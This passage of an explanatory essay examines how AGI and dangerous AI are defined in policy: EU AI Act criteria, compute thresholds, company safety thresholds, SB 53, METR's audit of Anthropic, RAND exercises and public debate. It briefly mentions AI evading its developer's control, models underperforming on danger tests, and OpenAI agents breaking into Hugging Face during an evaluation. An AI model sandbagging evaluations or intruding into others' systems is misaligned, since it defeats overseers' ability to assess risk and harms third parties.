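- test results, including how many tasks it can do, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- how many businesses and individuals use it, with a large impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

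Only some of the annex's criteria concern capability. The rest cover inputs and reach, so the Commission could designate a mediocre model because many European companies relied on it. The annex doesn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other, which gives officials flexibility but also gives companies a point to dispute in court.

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of the Commission designating a model in this way. It may not have needed to, since even the Claude models that fall below the Californian threshold could be well above 10²⁵ operations. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, equally capable models will fall below 10²⁵. Matching the example model, which took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.2 × 10²⁴ a year after that. Early in 2028, the Commission would have to start designating such models one at a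 time or lower its threshold.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is the closest European law comes to defining AGI. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition is based on capability and doesn't compare models with humans, so it avoids the question of which humans to choose. But it leaves "significant", "competently" and "wide" undefined, and the Commission resorted to a compute threshold in its July 2025 guidance. Under that guidance, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

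### Dangerous without being general

A third approach specifies the harm to be prevented, as SB 53 does in addition to setting a compute threshold. The law requires companies to plan for "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

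AI companies have written more specific thresholds into their own safety frameworks, which they revise often. The 2025 versions included the following.

| Company | Biology | Cyber attack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons | No formal threshold | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
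| OpenAI ("High" level) | Meaningfully helps novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Is worth as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with the past |

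None of these thresholds requires a model to be good at most things. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how a company might test the biological threshold. Testers ask novices to attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. If 4 out of 100 succeeded without the model and 16 out of 100 with it, the company would have reason for alarm, even if the model were bad at unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday.

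Some dangerous systems might not be language models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data as a precaution. A less careful group could include them, and regulators would not be alerted to its model by criteria based on compute or generality.

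The thresholds for AI research are harder to apply because they concern a whole company's progress, not just one model's test results. Besides the level in the table, Anthropic's 2025 policy set a higher threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year. OpenAI's highest level included a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. A company moving at three times the old pace would have passed Anthropic's threshold but remained well short of OpenAI's.

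In an investigation at Anthropic in October 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's own work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who interprets this as evidence that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The range is wide enough that someone else could reasonably conclude it has not.

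METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. That is better than relying on a company's own word, but the public has to trust the auditor because readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

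### What happens when a company crosses its own line

A company can weaken a threshold without changing its wording by weakening what it commits to do when the threshold is crossed. Critics of Anthropic, including the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, complain that the third version of its policy, from 2026, dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covers the argument and Amodei's reply, which cites costly choices such as delaying the release of Mythos.

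SB 53 gives these documents some legal force, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The developer still chooses what to put in it. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", and Calvin objects that it contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally, which are the ones most likely to automate AI research.

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 avoids the problem of definition in another way. Its voluntary commitments apply to companies by name, so nobody has to decide which systems are advanced enough to be covered. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the Accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The weakness of this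 approach is that the commitments don't cover other companies, which could also build dangerous systems.

California may start using compute measures again, for a different purpose. In November a panel convened by Newsom recommended that companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. This could mean capping the computing power a company devotes to it, Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. None of this is law yet. Such a cap would target the feared harm much more directly than a training threshold does, and compliance would be nearly as easy to measure, though companies would have to sort their computing by purpose. Anthropic already proposes publishing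 figures on how it divides up its compute.

### Five tests for a trigger

| | Training compute | Capability criteria | Danger thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance? | Yes, from the planned model and data | No, the model has to exist | No, and some effects appear only in use |
| Checkable by outsiders? | Easily with the company's records, badly without | Yes, with access to the finished model | Partly, and the best evidence may be secret |
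| Hard to game? | Fairly, except through efficiency | No, developers can train for tests or hold a model back | No, a model can underperform in these tests too |
| Slow to date? | No, the same ability needs a tenth of the compute after 15 months | The criteria last, the tests don't | Yes, helping a novice make a weapon stays dangerous |
| Close to the harm? | No | Somewhat | Yes |

Compute thresholds and danger thresholds have opposite strengths and weaknesses, which is a good reason to use them in sequence. A company planning to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations could notify a regulator beforehand. It would then test the model for specific dangers during training and again before using it internally, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed.

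A general capability score has limited use in this arrangement. It could help a regulator pick out models below the compute threshold that deserve testing, much as Annex XIII lets the Commission do. Sarma and colleagues suggest also using it as a signal for governments to revise their plans. Their examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

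The sequence would still miss a model like the hypothetical successor to Evo 2, because its training compute would stay below the threshold that triggers testing. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ operations for every kind of AI would catch it, along with a great many harmless systems. A separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences would be more precise. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10²³ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

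## How definitions steer policy exercises and public argument

A law can use a compute threshold without mentioning AGI. But officials advising a president in a crisis, or speakers on a panel, may have only the term "AGI" with no definition, and each must decide what it means. RAND has observed people doing this in a series of role-playing exercises.

### AGI reaches the president's advisers

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants usually play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session in which 10 to 16 people respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They hear a briefing and debate what to recommend, then do both again after the situation changes, usually for the worse. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says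 that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part in 52 of these exercises, covering nine scenarios, in about a year.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND's six runs of "Two Moonshots", a scenario that depends heavily on the meaning of AGI. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

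Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, later wrote that recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition and the assumed lead time. In their own summary, Predd and colleagues said only that the recommendations depended on these judgments.

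The effect of a three-month review depends on what the company has built. If it has built Amodei's "country of geniuses", tens of millions of tireless researchers could be at work within weeks, and the review would come too late. If it has built a model that matches typical adults on most cognitive tasks, the review would probably do little harm. An adviser with Amodei's list could ask the company whether the system can work alone for weeks and how many copies its chips can run. If the adviser asked whether the system is "really AGI", the answer would mostly show which definition the company prefers.

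Some disagreements came from participants' priorities, so two advisers could agree on every clause of Amodei's list and still disagree about how to deal with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

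Other RAND scenarios rely less on the term "AGI". In "Robot Insurgency", a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants' advice depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Identifying the attacker is also hard, but investigators can look for evidence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 119 participants faced the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. A group facing a pandemic doesn't need to decide whether the model that designed the virus was AGI.

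### What six runs can show

Participants in RAND's exercises brought their own ideas of AGI, and there was no control group for the definitions, so the exercises can't show that those ideas caused the advice. Someone who already sees China as the main threat may be drawn both to the idea of AGI as a decisive weapon and to an aggressive response, and might give the same advice if handed a different definition.

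RAND could test this by giving half of the groups one written definition and the other half another, but six groups would be too few. If three groups recommended emergency measures and three did not, two of the 20 possible ways to assign the definitions would match that split perfectly. A perfect match would therefore occur by chance one time in ten, even if the definitions had no effect.

In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and RAND chose some of the officials because they had already shown an interest in AI, so the participants are not a sample of any government either. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and they are waiting until they have many more runs before looking for trends.

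Exercises are better at revealing what advisers would need, because one group getting stuck is enough to expose a gap. Participants in Two Moonshots had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, and they wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. That ability would be useful under any definition of AGI. Identifying such needs also fits RAND's aim, which Girven describes as preparedness rather than prediction.

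### Two shows of hands in New York

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra described seeing a similar problem on a panel at DealBook, a business conference in New York. Most of the ten panellists were investors and technologists. The moderator asked whether they thought AGI, which he defined as "AIs that can do everything humans can do", was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight raised their hands. A little later he asked whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, and eight said it would.

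Cotra was in neither majority, so at least six of the other nine must have given both answers. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because AI that could do everything might be too expensive to replace most workers, or companies might take decades to adopt it. But when Cotra pressed some of the panellists, she recalls, they asked what AGI really means and said that "we kind of already have AGI", rather than offering either explanation.

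This is one person's memory of one panel, but it shows how people can use the same word without noticing that they disagree. Two panellists could both raise their hands for AGI by 2030 but mean different things by "AGI".

| Question about 2030 | First panellist | Second panellist |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI answer most expert questions well? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it work alone for weeks? | No | Yes |
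| Will it cost less than a skilled worker? | For a few tasks | For most remote jobs |
| Will millions of copies be running? | Yes, as assistants | Yes, in place of staff |
| Will there be AGI? | Yes | Yes |

The two disagree only on the middle three questions, which are also the only ones that matter much for jobs. A moderator who asked them separately would have found this out quickly.

The moderator had given a demanding definition of AGI, but it did little good because the panellists went back to the idea of AGI they already had. A less familiar term or "powerful AI" might have helped, though a show of hands on "powerful AI by 2030" could easily have the same problem. The benefit comes from asking about each clause of the definition separately.

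A list of capabilities can't expose every disagreement. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said that thoughtful people's estimates of how much AGI will add to economic growth range from 0.3 percentage points to more than 1,000% a year. Cotra thinks those who expect slow change rely on the past 150 years, when growth stayed at about 2% despite electricity and computers, while those who expect fast change rely on the past 10,000 years, when growth sped up many times. Both groups could agree on every capability on Amodei's list and still expect very different worlds in 2050.

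### Asking for capabilities and getting three answers

Policymakers have begun to ask for capability-based definitions. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and research groups met in the US Capitol to discuss the risks of AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that attendees repeatedly wanted to define AGI by its underlying capabilities rather than by a benchmark such as a law school admission test.

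Speakers then defined AGI in three ways. One described it as general cognitive labour, like having millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another described "deception machines" that would keep governments and armies in a permanent fog of war. A third described a system that could "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research.

The Federation of American Scientists calls these definitions complementary, but an official would prepare for each differently, watching chip supplies and the labour market for the first, propaganda and military intelligence for the second, and research inside a few companies for the third. Agreeing to define AGI by capabilities doesn't settle which capabilities matter, but it does make the choice visible, and a government could track all three.

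### Is AGI a goal worth having?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue against AGI as a goal and identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which a familiar word makes people think they share a goal. Toner similarly complains that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud", but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think people disagree about AGI partly because they want different things from AI, so better wording alone would not settle the disagreement.

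Another trap is presenting a choice about values as purely technical. OpenAI's definition, for example, makes economic value the measure of success. A third is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for.

Amodei's list holds up fairly well against the first objection, since a reader can accept some clauses and reject others. It does worse on values, because the fields he names don't include nursing or settling disputes, and someone who cared most about those would write a different list. No clause covers who controls the millions of copies or who benefits from their work. Still, readers can see what he chose and argue with it, which is harder with "most cognitive tasks".

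A precise list could make one of the traps worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that researchers chase high scores on popular tests because the rewards are large, whether or not the scores matter. The easier a clause is to measure, the more tempting it is to train for. A company might train its AI to work alone for more hours and neglect whether it asks for help when it should.

Their argument is weaker against using AGI in forecasts, because people can predict something without wanting it. They suggest pursuing many specific goals or, if researchers need one shared goal, "supporting and benefiting human beings". Nearly everyone could agree to that goal while meaning different things by it, so it risks creating the same illusion of consensus as AGI.

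### Does anything happen at the threshold?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a better definition of AGI would help much, because they don't think AI's effects will begin when AGI is reached, however it is defined. They argued this in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), after OpenAI's o3 model revived the debate over whether AGI already existed. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, they believe that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's impact will depend on how it spreads over the long term. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects built up over decades.

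This objection applies at least as strongly to powerful AI. Amodei's predictions start from its arrival, so they depend on that arrival making a difference. His six properties describe a system and how many copies of it can run. A system could have all six while hospitals, courts and factories carried on much as before.

The objection is strongest for jobs and productivity, which depend on what employers do. It is weaker for AI research, because a company can use a new model in its own laboratory the same day. It hardly applies to some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation, and no customer had to adopt them first. A list of capabilities is useful here because people can ask whether each one must be widely adopted before it has effects.

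The answer also affects what counts as winning a race with China. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) reports that participants in a discussion of US–China competition criticised the "AGI race" for its unclear timelines, metrics and theories of victory. They thought the United States led in building advanced models but lagged in adopting them, while China had focused on using existing ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the country that reaches AGI first may gain little from it, and the aggressive response that some of RAND's participants wanted would carry large risks for little benefit.

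People who disagree about how fast AI will change society can also sound further apart than they are. Cotra says that people who fear catastrophe often expect AI to overturn society within months or a few years, and would like it to take perhaps ten. Accelerationists expect the benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. The two groups therefore argue for opposite changes in speed, even though the timelines they want are much closer together than the ones they expect.

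### Can a label make people complacent?

Todd worries that calling today's systems AGI makes AGI seem unimportant. Cotra thinks this is already happening. She says the idea of AGI has become "watered down" as it has gone mainstream, and many people have stopped caring whether it arrives. They expect the next 25 years to bring roughly as much change as the last 25.

The worry is plausible, but it is a weak reason for choosing a definition. If it is acceptable to define AGI strictly to keep the public alert, it is also acceptable to define it loosely to keep the public calm. Todd's better argument is that AI in early 2026 did not meet the most prominent definitions as written.

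Capability lists make complacency less likely because "better than nearly all mathematicians, unable to run a project for a month" is hard to interpret as "nothing much has changed". But a strict list may still lead an official to relax too soon on learning that powerful AI does not yet exist, since a model can be dangerous without meeting all six clauses.

### Whose interests does a definition serve?

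Fletcher and Khan call AI companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments". In their view, a definition directs attention to some abilities, supports the company's business model, and influences what outsiders measure and which problems the company can put off. The AI Now Institute similarly complains that the promise of imminent AGI is skewing debates about how AI affects society.

A company's opponents can also have a stake in how AGI is defined. Fletcher and Khan cite a 2024 filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. At the time, Microsoft's commercial rights were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so a loose definition suited Musk, who opposed both companies.

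"Powerful AI" deserves the same suspicion. Anthropic told the White House that it was coming soon, and in the same document asked for export controls and more electricity for AI. A definition that makes the company's future product sound as important as a new country helps with both requests. Senior people at Anthropic have also used different terms. Fletcher and Khan report that its president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some current models may already be a kind of AGI. Ben Mann, a co-founder, prefers "transformative AI", which he would consider achieved once AI could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, by employers who didn't realise it was AI. A company that uses several terms can tell customers it has already passed one threshold and tell governments it has yet to reach another, without saying anything false.

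A self-interested definition may still be a good one if outsiders can use it against the company that wrote it. Amodei's does well by this standard, because anyone can point out that Claude has not been shown to work alone for weeks. Anthropic made it less useful for this purpose by publishing a second version that is easier to meet.

### The case for keeping a vague word

One argument for keeping "AGI" is that people already know the term, though the evidence for this is mixed. Todd reports that only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference, and only about 10% of the public, seemed to know what the letters stand for. But almost all search traffic is for "AI" and "AGI", and "transformative AI" has not caught on in ten years. He calls the AI Futures Project's milestones more precise but "a lot less catchy".

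People who would never agree on the details can also unite behind a vague word. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told Axios (2025) that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that the United States had to be the first mover. A politician can support that without choosing a definition of AGI. Participants at the Capitol meeting disagreed about what AGI is and when it will come, but broadly agreed that the government should start planning early and improve its technical understanding.

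Vagueness can even be useful over the long run. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the argument that privacy is an "essentially contested" concept, and that disagreement about its meaning lets the concept adapt as technology changes. People could keep arguing about what AGI means in the same way, and learn something about what they want from AI.

Phrases that sound precise can also lose listeners. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that people interpret them very differently. To avoid this, she describes a consequence in detail, as with self-sufficient AI, which would carry on after every human had died. That description holds people's attention, and listeners who find the idea absurd know at once that they disagree with her.

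A coalition that agrees only on a vague term can split when its members have to choose a policy. RAND's participants could all take AGI seriously and still disagree about whether to confront China or seek an understanding with it. Vagueness is an even bigger problem between rivals than between allies. Brookings (2025) describes a dialogue on AI and national security in which American and Chinese experts met 11 times over more than five years. Early on, they found that without shared definitions they could not tell precisely what the other side thought on critical questions, so the two teams wrote a glossary together.
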